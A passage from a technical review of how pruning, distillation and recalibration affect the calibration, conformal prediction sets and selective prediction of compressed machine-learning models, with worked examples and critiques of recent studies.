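We can learn little about current language models from the image studies, because developers often prune language models without much retraining. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, studied structured pruning that removes whole attention layers from five Mistral, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They compared each attention layer's input with its output on a small sample of text, and removed the layers that changed their input least. They removed up to 16 layers, one at a time, and measured ECE on eight sets of questions with fixed answers.

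Moderate pruning often had little effect on accuracy. Removing 8 of Mistral's 32 attention layers lowered its accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, only from 80.9% to 79.8%. But ECE generally rose for Mistral and Llama-3 as the researchers removed more layers, and it sometimes changed sharply with very little change in accuracy. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that small changes in the logits can alter a model's confidence without changing its top answer.

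The Qwen models were an exception, as their ECE improved with pruning on three sentiment tests. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that confidence and accuracy both fell, which narrowed the gap between them. This is the same effect as in the invented example of the network with 96% confidence, where ECE can improve even when the model gets worse.

Some of the changes probably have more to do with the prompts than with a loss of ability. Llama-2's accuracy on film reviews rose from 62.3% to 78.0% when the researchers removed a single layer. Removing the layer probably shifted the balance between the two answer words rather than improving the model's understanding of reviews. Such a shift can change many answers at once when a model favours one of the words. Tropeano and colleagues found that accuracy and ECE were less stable on tasks with short answers, which fits this explanation.

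These studies show that miscalibration can arise without a teacher. None of them compares a pruned model with an ordinary distilled student of the same size, so they do not show whether pruning or distillation causes more miscalibration.

### Recalibration after compression

A temperature fitted to the original model may not calibrate the compressed one. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) reports a test of this with a different kind of pruning, which discards parts of the input image and leaves the weights unchanged. The models answered yes-or-no questions about what was in a picture. With the original temperature, one pruning method still had an ECE of 0.178, and the ECE of two others rose from below 0.01 to about 0.04. Fitting a new temperature to each pruned model brought every ECE to 0.07 or less.

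Temperature scaling, as usual, did not make the models better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For one pruning method, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 80% for the original model. Split conformal prediction can also correct a compressed model, and it makes this kind of information loss easier to see.

### Split conformal prediction

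Split conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of one answer with a confidence. A developer chooses how often the set should contain the correct label and uses held-out labelled examples to decide how large the sets must be. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the correct label.

The method gives every possible label a score, commonly $s(x,y)=-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is low when the model considers the label probable. Given $n$ held-out examples and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, it sorts the scores of the correct labels and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where

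$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

For a new input, the set contains every label with a score of at most $\hat q$.

Suppose a developer has nine held-out examples and wants 80% coverage, so $k=8$. The invented values below are the probabilities that two models give to the correct labels, sorted from highest to lowest.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
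| Original model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Pruned model | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The original model's sets contain every label with a probability of at least 0.20, and the pruned model's sets contain every label with a probability of at least 0.10. Suppose a new text has four possible labels. If the original model gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, its set contains only the first label. If the pruned model gives them 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, its set contains all four and is useless for this text, even though both models have the promised coverage.

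The guarantee assumes that the new example comes from the same source as the nine held-out ones. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. The set misses the correct label only if that score is ninth or tenth, which happens at most 20% of the time.

*Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (Shihab, Habib and Mondal, 2026) emphasises that this argument would hold even for a randomly pruned model. Good coverage is therefore no evidence that pruning preserved a model's knowledge, and the size of the prediction sets is more informative. The argument does require the developer to finish pruning and choosing settings before using the held-out examples. The guarantee can fail under a distribution shift, and because it is an average over all inputs, coverage may be much lower for a rare class.

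### Calibration-Preserving Pruning

Shihab and colleagues designed a pruning method to keep these sets small. It adds a second measure of importance to an existing method, either Wanda, which favours large weights that multiply large inputs, or SparseGPT, which tries to preserve each layer's output. For a weight $\theta_j$, the added measure is

$$I_j=\theta_j^2\;\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial s(X,Y)}{\partial\theta_j}\right)^2\right]$$

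Setting $\theta_j$ to zero changes the score by roughly $\theta_j$ times the derivative, so $I_j$ estimates the average squared change. The method rescales both measures and combines them, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 on the new one. It prunes a model with each weight, then chooses the weight that gives the smallest prediction sets on validation data, among those that keep accuracy within 2 points of the existing method's and coverage at 88% or more. It sets the final threshold on separate data.

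The main experiments used pruned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model, with a coverage target of 90%. The table shows accuracy in percent and average set size with half the weights removed. CPP stands for Calibration-Preserving Pruning. Actual coverage was between 90.0% and 90.2% in every case.

| Dataset | Labels | Wanda | Wanda with CPP | SparseGPT | SparseGPT with CPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
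| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 31.0 / 11.2 | 29.5 / 9.0 | 34.7 / 10.1 | 36.6 / 8.6 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 28.2 / 39.8 | 31.6 / 34.2 | 32.7 / 36.7 | 35.1 / 32.1 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 24.7 / 73.4 | 28.6 / 64.8 | 29.2 / 68.9 | 32.6 / 61.7 |

CPP reduced the average set size by 10% to 20%, and accuracy improved in five of the six comparisons. Much of the benefit seems to come from using labelled examples during pruning. When the researchers combined Wanda with SNIP, an older measure of how much each weight affects the loss on such examples, DBpedia-14 sets averaged 9.2 labels and accuracy was 35.2%. CPP's sets averaged 9.0 labels, but its accuracy was 29.7%, and few users would accept that loss of accuracy for 0.2 fewer labels.

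A more elaborate version of CPP measures each weight's effect on labels near the threshold, because only those labels can enter or leave a set. With SparseGPT, it reduced the DBpedia-14 sets to 7.8 labels and raised accuracy to 37.2%. The final results don't include ECE, so they don't show whether the method preserves calibration in the usual sense, despite its name.

### The value of nine labels out of fourteen

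DBpedia-14 sorts descriptions into 14 categories, such as company, athlete and plant. A method that ignored the text could achieve 90% coverage by leaving out each label at random 10% of the time, and its sets would average 12.6 labels. Sets averaging nine labels are therefore informative, since they rule out five categories on average, compared with 1.4 for the random method.

That is still not much for most purposes. A reviewer given nine possible categories has nearly as much work as one given all fourteen. The sets might help a second, larger model by narrowing its options, but a system that needs one answer would have to rely on a model that is right about a third of the time. The average also doesn't show how the sizes vary. If half the sets had four labels and half had all fourteen, the average would be nine, and the smaller sets would be useful.

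An unpruned Llama-3-8B had an average set of 4.5 labels on DBpedia-14. SparseGPT increased this to 8.9, and CPP brought it down to 7.2, reversing less than half of the increase. RoBERTa-base is far smaller than either language model, yet with half its weights removed by ordinary magnitude pruning, it had 93.4% accuracy and an average set of 2.3 labels. For this classification task, choosing a more suitable model would help more than finding a better way to prune Qwen.

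The same comparison with random sets raises doubts about some other results. On AG News, which has four categories, random sets with 90% coverage would average 3.6 labels. The sets from Qwen pruned with Wanda averaged 3.86 at 50% sparsity. They left out only 0.14 labels per text but missed the correct label 10% of the time, so about 70% of the labels they left out were correct. A model with any knowledge of the task should mostly leave out wrong labels. Shihab and colleagues had already withdrawn some pilot results because the set sizes were mathematically impossible at the reported coverage. The AG News figures are possible, but strange enough that the DBpedia-14 results need independent replication.

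## Selective prediction and detection of unfamiliar inputs

A model that can only narrow fourteen labels down to nine should often give no answer. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, and a person or a larger model can take over. This works only if the model is usually more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and neither high accuracy nor good calibration guarantees that.

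### Risk, coverage and AUROC

In selective prediction, coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If $s_i$ is the model's confidence on input $i$, $N$ the number of inputs and $\tau$ the threshold, then

$$\text{coverage}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge\tau\}}{N},\qquad \text{risk}(\tau)=\frac{\#\{i: s_i\ge\tau\text{ and answer } i \text{ is wrong}\}}{\#\{i: s_i\ge\tau\}}$$

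A lower threshold raises coverage and usually risk. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every threshold. The area under this curve (AURC) is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower AURC is better.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how confidence ranks answers. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and random confidence would give 0.5.

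Model A is the teacher from the earlier worked example on calibration. It gets 850 of 1,000 questions right, with a confidence of 0.95 on 600 answers and 0.70 on the other 400. Model B also gets 850 right but gives every answer a confidence of 0.85. Both have an ECE of 0.

| | Model A | Model B | Perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 60% coverage | 5% | 15% | 0% |
| Risk at 80% coverage | 11.25% | 15% | 0% |
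| Risk at 100% coverage | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| AURC | 0.073 | 0.150 | 0.012 |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If Model A answers only the 600 questions it is more confident about, it makes 30 errors. Model B's confidence doesn't help choose between questions, so a developer who wants 600 answers has to pick them at random and gets about 90 errors. Conversely, a model can rank its answers perfectly but be badly calibrated. If it gives its right answers a confidence of 0.99 and its wrong ones 0.98, its AUROC is 1, but if half its answers are wrong, its ECE is almost 0.5.

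AUROC can also measure how well confidence separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, which is a different ability from separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model gets 45% of unfamiliar questions right, using a perfect detector to reject unfamiliar questions would discard those right answers and keep every mistake on familiar questions.

AURC depends on accuracy as well as ranking, so a student that is less accurate than its teacher will usually have a higher AURC even if it ranks its answers equally well. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) therefore compares each model with a perfect ordering of its own answers. For a model with accuracy $a$, that ordering makes no errors until coverage reaches $a$, after which its risk at coverage $c$ is $1-a/c$. The area between the model's risk-coverage curve and the perfect ordering's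 curve is the excess AURC, or E-AURC. In the example, it is 0.061 for Model A and 0.138 for Model B.

E-AURC doesn't entirely remove the effect of accuracy. When confidence is random, it equals $-a\ln a$, where $a$ is accuracy. This is 0.095 for a model with 90% accuracy and 0.306 for one with 60%.

### Temperature scaling and the order of answers

In the same worked example, temperature scaling removed nearly all of the student's ECE but left its AUROC at 0.61. In a two-class task, the confidence after scaling is

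$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta/T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit. Whatever the temperature, a larger $\Delta$ means higher confidence. The order of the answers can't change, and neither can the risk-coverage curve. The developer has to choose a new threshold, but at any given coverage the model answers the same questions as before.

With three or more classes, the order can change. Rabanser and Papernot give this example:

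| Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two rival classes at a moderate distance, while the second has one very close rival and one distant one. A high temperature gives distant rivals more influence relative to close ones, enough here to reverse the order of the two inputs.

Two inputs swap places in the confidence ranking whenever the temperature at which their confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted value. This can happen without finely tuned logits, so Rabanser and Papernot go too far in arguing that such reversals require them and are therefore very rare.

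Their experiments are better evidence. They trained a small convolutional network, a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and compared four sources of confidence: the highest class probability, that probability after temperature scaling, a training method that relabels uncertain examples, and an ensemble of five networks. Temperature scaling lowered ECE for all three networks but left E-AURC almost unchanged. The ensembles reduced E-AURC most, because averaging several networks can lower confidence on one input and raise it on another. If a student can learn to rank inputs by confidence as an ensemble does, distillation could therefore improve selective prediction in a way that recalibration cannot.

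In another test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small network on a ResNet-18's internal features to predict the classifier's mistakes. The results on CIFAR-100 and photographs of car models suggest that the small network found information about mistakes that the classifier's confidence did not reflect. This fits Brown and Russell's finding that a probe on a teacher's hidden states was more accurate than the teacher's answers.

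### Model size and distribution shift

Rabanser and Papernot also report that larger models come closer to a perfect ordering. This would put smaller students at a disadvantage, but the effect of accuracy on E-AURC may explain the result. The table shows the reported figures for two sizes of Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests. The last two columns use the formula for random confidence given above.

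| Model and test | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC with random confidence | Share of the random gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, ARC-Challenge | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 65% |
| 12 billion, ARC-Challenge | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 65% |
| 4 billion, MMLU | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 65% |
| 12 billion, MMLU | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 63% |

By this comparison, the smaller model ranked its answers about as well as the larger one. It simply had more wrong answers to rank.

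The researchers also tested classifiers under shift, using CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted photographs that Mitra and colleagues used, and tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The distance from the perfect ordering grew as corruption became more severe, and it also grew on the new hospital's images. The researchers conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. These results need the same caution as the earlier ones. Accuracy also falls under corruption, so some of the growth would occur even if ranking were no worse. Whether the cause is worse ranking or lower accuracy may not matter much to a user, because a threshold chosen on clean images will let through more errors than expected in either case.

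### Mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions

A deployed model usually receives a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) designed a test for this mix in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained an undistilled BERT-base on SQuAD to find answers in passages, then tested it on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from one of five other datasets. The developer could use 2,000 examples from another of the five, but none from the unfamiliar dataset in the test. These examples represent unfamiliar data that a developer can foresee. They averaged the results over all 20 pairings of foreseen and test datasets.

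BERT correctly answered 81% of the questions in SQuAD, 40% to 48% in four of the other five datasets, and 18% in the fifth. Rejecting every unfamiliar question would therefore have discarded many correct answers.

The usual approach treats the highest probability as confidence, which caused a problem only when familiar and unfamiliar questions were mixed. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on familiar questions from SQuAD but only 45% of the time on unfamiliar ones, so any single threshold accepted too many unfamiliar questions relative to familiar ones. Calibration and ranking are different properties, but miscalibration that varies between domains produces bad ranking when the domains are mixed.

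The researchers trained a second model, called a calibrator, to predict whether BERT's answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) whose inputs were BERT's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and answer.

| Source of confidence | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 48.2% | 21.1% | 0.205 |
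| Calibrator trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% | 0.193 |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and foreseen data | 56.1% | 29.4% | 0.185 |
| Perfect order | 74.9% | 66.6% | 0.096 |

The calibrator helped, but its ordering was still far from perfect. Part of its advantage may come from recognising datasets. Removing passage length, which differs a lot between datasets, lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. That drop is more than half of the calibrator's improvement over using the highest probability.

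Kamath and colleagues varied the mixture of familiar and unfamiliar questions and found that the calibrator had almost no advantage when the questions were all of one kind. Testing a compressed model on each kind separately can therefore miss a weakness that appears only when they are mixed. If distillation made a student more overconfident on unfamiliar questions, the student could match its teacher's AUROC on each dataset and still do worse on the mixture.

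### Students of ensembles

There is some evidence that distillation does this to students of ensembles. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (Englesson and Azizpour, 2019) trained ensembles of ResNets on CIFAR-10 and distilled each into a single ResNet. In the basic version, the student trained only on the ensemble's average probabilities at a temperature of 1.

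On CIFAR-10 test images, the student's probabilities were about as good as the ensemble's by Brier score and negative log-likelihood (the cross-entropy on the correct class). The researchers then tested both on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. None of the ten CIFAR-10 classes is a number, so a good model should have low confidence on every image. The student's predictions had lower entropy than the ensemble's, meaning it was more confident on these images.

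A likely reason is that ensemble members agree on images close to their training data and disagree elsewhere, so a student that sees their average prediction only on training images learns little about the disagreement. The remedy the researchers tried fits this explanation. In their standard version, the student saw cropped and mirrored images but was trained to match the ensemble's predictions for the originals. When it was trained to match the ensemble's predictions for the altered images instead, it became noticeably less certain on SVHN.

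However, Englesson and Azizpour show histograms of entropy, not AUROC. A student that is more confident than its teacher on both datasets could still distinguish the datasets equally well. They also compare one network with several, so their results show only that distillation did not transfer all of the ensemble's uncertainty. Testing whether distillation made a single network worse would require the same histogram for a network of the student's size trained on labels.

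### Passing hard inputs to the teacher

A developer who keeps the teacher can let the student answer easy inputs and send the rest to the teacher. Rawat, Zaheer and colleagues (2021), in *When in Doubt, Summon the Titans*, base this decision on the student's margin, the difference between its two highest probabilities. The student answers if the margin reaches a threshold $\rho$, and otherwise the teacher does. If the student costs $c_S$ per input, the teacher costs $c_T$ and a share $d$ of inputs goes to the teacher, the average cost is

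$$c_S+d\,c_T$$

On CIFAR-100, the teacher was EfficientNet-L2, a very large image classifier, and the student was a ResNet-32 with 72% accuracy. When the student passed about 40% of the images to the teacher, the pair came close to the teacher's accuracy. If the student had passed a random 40%, its mistakes on the rest would have limited the pair's accuracy to 83%. Some pairs in the study reached 90%, so the student's margin identified many of its mistakes. The benefits were similar on ImageNet, MNLI and SQuAD.

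The best student was neither the smallest nor the most accurate. When both student and teacher were ResNets, a very small student passed most images to the teacher, and a large one needed nearly as much computation as the teacher. The most efficient pair matched the teacher's accuracy with 45% less computation.

Rawat and colleagues also changed the distillation. For 30 of the 100 classes, the student learned the teacher's probabilities. For the other 70, it learned the true label with some probability spread evenly over all classes, which makes it less confident there. The student then answered whenever it predicted one of the 30 classes. Raising the spreading weight from 0 to 0.6 increased the share of images it answered from those classes from 74% to 84%. Accuracy on those classes stayed at 88%, but accuracy over all 100 fell from 88% to 86%.

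A student trained with ordinary distillation and using the margin rule also had to send about 40% of images to the teacher to approach the teacher's accuracy. The special training therefore seems most useful when a few classes make up most of the inputs.

Rawat and colleagues call the other 70 classes "out-of-domain", but these images came from the same dataset as the rest, so the experiments don't test the system under shift. An overconfident student would be especially harmful under shift, because it would keep the inputs that most need to go to the teacher. The teacher may fail on shifted inputs too. Passing on an input improves the result only if the teacher gets it right and the student doesn't, so even a student that perfectly identified its own mistakes would pass on some inputs that the teacher also gets wrong.

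Few studies directly compare the risk-coverage curves of a teacher and its student. Rawat and colleagues measure the accuracy of the pair, and Englesson and Azizpour don't measure selective prediction. Rabanser and Papernot recommend distillation from a stronger teacher to reduce the gap from a perfect ordering, but don't test it. Kim and colleagues' ranking result on Banking77 compares two ways of training a student, not a student with its teacher. So it is unclear how much of a teacher's ability to rank its own answers usually survives distillation.

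### SAFE-KD

The margin threshold in a two-stage system does not guarantee a limit on the student's errors. Khazem (2026), in *SAFE-KD*, tries to provide such a guarantee for early-exit networks, which attach small classifiers at several depths and stop at the first one that is confident enough. Hard images continue to deeper layers of the same network, so the system doesn't need a separate large model. During training, each exit learns from the labels, from a teacher whose weights are a running average of the network's own, and from the final exit.

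The developer chooses a maximum error rate. Conformal risk control, a method related to split conformal prediction, then sets each exit's threshold using held-out labelled images. It picks the loosest threshold whose estimated error, corrected for the size of the held-out set, stays within the limit. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 with a 5% limit. Depth is the average share of the network that an image passes through.

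| Exit rule | Error among early exits | Overall accuracy | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence of at least 0.9 | 6.8% | 81.5% | 0.72 |
| Entropy below 0.5 | 7.5% | 80.9% | 0.65 |
| SAFE-KD | 4.8% | 82.3% | 0.59 |

The first two rows come from a baseline network, so they don't separate the benefit of better thresholds from the benefit of better training. Removing distillation while keeping the 5% limit raised the average depth from 0.59 to 0.88, which suggests that training matters a lot. A weak early exit needs a very strict threshold to stay within the limit, so few images stop early.

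The guarantee, like that of split conformal prediction, assumes that held-out and new images are exchangeable, as they are when drawn independently from the same source, so a distribution shift can break it. Khazem reports that SAFE-KD had lower error than other methods at the first and last exits on corrupted images, but this error differs from the quantity in the guarantee, which concerns only the images that stop early. Khazem also notes that using fewer than 500 held-out images makes the thresholds overly cautious.

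Even without a shift, the guarantee is less clear than it appears. The paper defines risk as the error rate among accepted images, but later says the guarantee controls a "confidence shortfall event". It says this event aligns with the error rate in practice, but a low rate of such events doesn't imply a low error rate.

The thresholds are also set separately for each exit, although an image reaches the second exit only if the first rejects it. Suppose the second exit would accept 800 of 1,000 images and get 40 wrong, or 5%. If the first exit accepts 500 of the easiest, on which the second would have made only 5 errors, the second gets 35 of the remaining 300 wrong, almost 12%. Khazem suggests controlling a single error budget for all the exits but leaves this to future work.

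### Conformalized credal inference

A small model might also estimate how far its probabilities are likely to be from those of a larger model that is no longer available. Huang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Calibration via Conformalized Credal Inference*, do this after training, without changing the small model:

1. They run both models on unlabelled inputs and measure the divergence between their probabilities on each one, for example with KL divergence.
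2. They use the split conformal rule to choose a radius that is at least as large as about 90% of these divergences.
3. When the small model is in use, they form a credal set, which contains every probability distribution within that radius of the small model's own.

For exchangeable inputs, at least 90% of these sets will contain the distribution that the large model would have produced. This is "coverage" as defined for prediction sets, except that the sets contain distributions instead of labels. Coverage guarantees only agreement with the large model, so if that model is overconfident, a set can contain its prediction and still be misleading about the correct answer.

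To get a single prediction from the set, the researchers find the lowest and highest probability it allows for each class. They then go the same fraction of the way up every range, choosing the fraction that makes the probabilities sum to one. If the ranges for cat, dog and truck are 0.60–0.90, 0.06–0.26 and 0.04–0.14, the fraction is one half and the prediction is 0.75, 0.16 and 0.09.

The researchers tested the method on three CIFAR-10 classes and on the language-inference dataset SNLI. The small models were smaller architectures or quantized versions, not distilled students. With suitable settings, the method lowered their ECE by about 4% on images and 5% on text, presumably in percentage points, with little or no loss of accuracy. It also gave a lower ECE than the Laplace approximation, which averages predictions over plausible values of the small model's weights. The large SNLI model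 had been temperature-scaled, but the small one had not. Scaling the small model too would have been a useful control, although temperature scaling needs labels and the new method doesn't.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a device could abstain when its credal set is too large. This probably adds little to an ordinary confidence threshold, because the set's radius is the same for every input and the set therefore depends only on the small model's probabilities. Two inputs with the same probabilities get the same set, even if the small model is right about one and wrong about the other. The method measures how much the small model typically differs from the large one, but it doesn't identify the inputs on which they disagree.

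## Calibration subsets in repeated self-distillation

Temperature scaling, pruning and split conformal prediction each need a sample of data, and researchers often call all three samples a "calibration set". The three serve different purposes:

| | Recalibration set | Compression data | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Fit a temperature or another confidence correction | Decide which weights to remove or how to approximate a layer | Set the threshold for prediction sets |
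| Labels | Needed | Usually not needed | Needed |
| Main requirement | Resembles the data in use, and the model hasn't trained on it | Covers the abilities that the model should keep | Comes from the same source as new inputs and played no part in earlier choices |

A developer with few labelled examples may want to use one sample for everything, especially in repeated self-distillation, where each student becomes the next teacher and every round may need held-out data again.

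### One sample with two uses

A model that has adapted to a sample does better on it than on new data. In *Constrained Edge AI Deployment*, Sander, Moe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a pruned language model on a set of multiple-choice questions. At one stage it got 99.0% of those questions right, but only 63.9% of new ones. The model would show almost no overconfidence on the training questions, so a temperature fitted to them would make almost no correction for it. The harm is probably much smaller with a pruning method such as Wanda, which uses its sample only to measure the size of each layer's inputs.

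Reuse can also break the conformal guarantee. In the earlier case of nine held-out examples and an 80% coverage target, suppose the model had trained on all nine and gave each correct label a probability of at least 0.98. The prediction sets would then include only labels with a probability of about 0.98 or more. If the correct label reached that level on only 60% of new inputs, coverage would be 60% instead of 80%. Shihab and colleagues avoided this in Calibration-Preserving Pruning by setting the final threshold on separate data.

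Fitting one temperature on the conformal set does far less damage, because one parameter can't overfit several hundred examples by much. It still breaks the assumption behind the guarantee, because the held-out scores have influenced the model's probabilities and the new input's score has not.

### Self-distillation over several generations

Multi-generation self-distillation works as follows:

1. Train a network on the labels.
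2. Train a new network with the same architecture to match the first one's probabilities on the training data.
3. Use the second network as the teacher of a third, and repeat.

In repeated self-distillation, the teacher has no extra information, unlike in on-policy self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt. Any improvement must therefore come from the ways each student fails to copy its teacher.

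*Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, by Zhilu Zhang and Mert Sabuncu, offers an explanation for the improvement. They trained ten generations of ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100, for 150 epochs each. They trained every network after the first without labels, at a temperature of 1. Test accuracy generally rose with each generation, as did two properties of the teachers' predictions on the training images.

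One is average predictive uncertainty, the mean entropy of the predictions. The other is confidence diversity, which measures how much the probability of the correct class varies from image to image. If $C$ is that probability and $p_C$ its density over the training set, confidence diversity is the differential entropy

$$h(C)=-\int p_C(c)\,\log p_C(c)\,dc$$

If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1, $h(C)$ is about −2.3, and if they are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, it is about −0.7. Two teachers can have the same average entropy but differ in how much their probabilities vary across images. In a two-class task, for example, one teacher might give the correct class a probability of 0.80 on every image, while another gives it 0.90 on half the images and 0.59 on the rest. Both have an average entropy of about 0.50 nats, but only the second teacher's probabilities distinguish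 typical images from ambiguous ones.

Zhang and Sabuncu attribute the growing uncertainty partly to early stopping. Each student stops training before it has matched its teacher's confidence in the correct class, and the next student trains on those less confident predictions.

If this is right, a developer should be able to get the same benefit by softening one teacher's predictions directly. The researchers tested this with one teacher and one generation of students, raising the temperature only for the teacher. The best students were much more accurate than any of the ten generations trained at a temperature of 1. Uncertainty kept rising with temperature, but diversity levelled off at a temperature of about 2.5, where accuracy also stopped improving. This pattern is suggestive, but temperature changes both uncertainty and diversity, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

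### Uncertainty on the right examples

Label smoothing is a better test because it adds uncertainty without diversity, by moving a fixed share of each label's probability to the other classes. Zhang and Sabuncu compared it with one generation of self-distillation on three image datasets, running every experiment five times. They chose the teacher's temperature so that both methods gave the correct class an average target probability of about 0.85. Self-distillation had higher accuracy in every experiment and generally a much lower expected calibration error (ECE).

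They explain the relation between the two methods by treating the targets as prior beliefs about each image. If $z$ stands for the student's probabilities, $f$ for the teacher's logits and $y$ for the correct class, the loss for one image is

$$-\log z_y-\beta\,\omega\sum_c \mathrm{softmax}(f/T)_c\,\log z_c$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the prior and $\omega$ is a weight for the image. In practice $\omega$ varied so little that they left it out, which gives the usual distillation loss with temperature on the teacher only. As $T$ grows, the prior approaches equal probabilities for all classes, and the method becomes label smoothing.

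The self-distilled targets also contain information about which wrong classes are plausible, so that comparison doesn't isolate diversity either. Beta smoothing comes closer. It smooths each label by a different random amount, with the least smoothing for the images on which the network is most confident. It beat ordinary label smoothing on accuracy in all but one experiment, but most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers assigned the same random amounts without regard to confidence. Diversity alone therefore seems to do little, and the benefit seems to come from matching the amount of smoothing to the network's confidence.

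There is less evidence on calibration for repeated distillation than for a single round. The paper reports that negative log-likelihood improved over the ten generations, but this measure also improves when accuracy rises. The ECE results all come from one generation. In one setting, students of a teacher softened at temperatures above 3 had a relatively high ECE, probably because the teacher's predictions were too unconfident. One of these students also had excellent accuracy, so a developer who chose the temperature by accuracy would have missed the problem.

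### A toy case of drift

Repeated softening can turn overconfidence into underconfidence. In an invented two-class example, the first teacher gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and is right 90% of the time. Each student copies its targets perfectly, and accuracy never changes.

Dividing only the teacher's logits by 2 takes the square root of the odds in each round. A confidence of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, falls to 4.4 to 1 after one round and 2.1 to 1 after two. The last column adds the true labels with a weight of 0.4 and assumes they agree with the teacher's answers.

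| | Teacher softened | Confidence minus accuracy | Both sides softened | Teacher softened, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 0.95 | +0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| First student | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Second student | 0.68 | −0.22 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Third student | 0.59 | −0.31 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The first round of softening turns the original overconfidence into underconfidence, and every later round makes the underconfidence worse. Including labels with a weight of 0.4 limits this drift, so confidence settles at 0.80 instead of falling towards 0.50. When both teacher and student use the temperature, as in the standard loss, confidence doesn't drift, but the original overconfidence remains.

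Real students also differ from their teachers in ways that depend on when training stops, so actual drift could be faster, slower or in the other direction. The toy case shows only that the number of rounds and the temperature have to be chosen together.

### Refitting in every round

Temperature scaling can repair this drift. A temperature of about one third, fitted on held-out data, would raise the second student's confidence from 0.68 to 0.90. The developer can also correct each model before using it to train the next. A corrected teacher with a confidence of 0.90 produces a student with a confidence of 0.75, and correcting that student brings its confidence back to 0.90. Without that correction, the next student's confidence would fall to 0.63.

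Waiting until the end to refit the temperature is riskier because softening pushes different confidences together. Suppose the first teacher gives some answers 0.95 and others 0.70, and after five rounds these become 0.52 and 0.51. If each student copied its teacher perfectly, a temperature of 1/32 would recover the original values. But it would also multiply any error in the last student's logits by 32, so a small error could reverse the order of two answers. Frequent refitting prevents errors from being magnified this much.

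Reusing the same held-out items for these corrections doesn't make the calibration error grow from round to round, as long as no model trains on them. Suppose that 500 items happen to be slightly easy, so that accuracy is 92% on them but 90% on new inputs. Each round's correction replaces the last and sets confidence to 0.92, so the final model is 2 points overconfident on new inputs, regardless of the number of rounds. A new set of 500 items in the final round would be just as likely to be too easy or too hard as the original set. However, reuse hides the error from the developer, because the model looks perfectly calibrated on those items in every round.

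Selection is more dangerous. Suppose a developer doesn't refit but trains ten generations and keeps the one with the smallest gap between confidence and accuracy on the 500 items. If every generation is really 4 points overconfident, chance alone moves each measured gap by about 1.3 points. With independent errors, the best of the ten would appear only about 1.9 points overconfident on average. If the developer also varies temperature and label weight, for 100 combinations in all, the best would appear less than a point overconfident. In both cases, the selected model would still be 4 points overconfident on new items.

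In practice, successive generations answer many of the same items the same way, so their errors aren't independent and the illusory improvement from selection is smaller. Some generations may also really be better than others, so selection can help. But the ECE on the items used for selection is no longer an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's ECE.

### Updating the targets within one training run

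Adelöw, Gamba and Maki (2025) avoid separate generations in *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* by letting a network revise its own training targets after every pass over the data. They earlier called the method Bayesian Self-Distillation.

Each training image has a list of counts $a$, one for each class. The labelled class starts with a large count, such as 1,000, and the others start at zero or close to it. After each pass $t$, the method shrinks the old counts and adds the network's latest probabilities $p$:

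$$a^{(t)}=\gamma\,a^{(t-1)}+p^{(t)}$$

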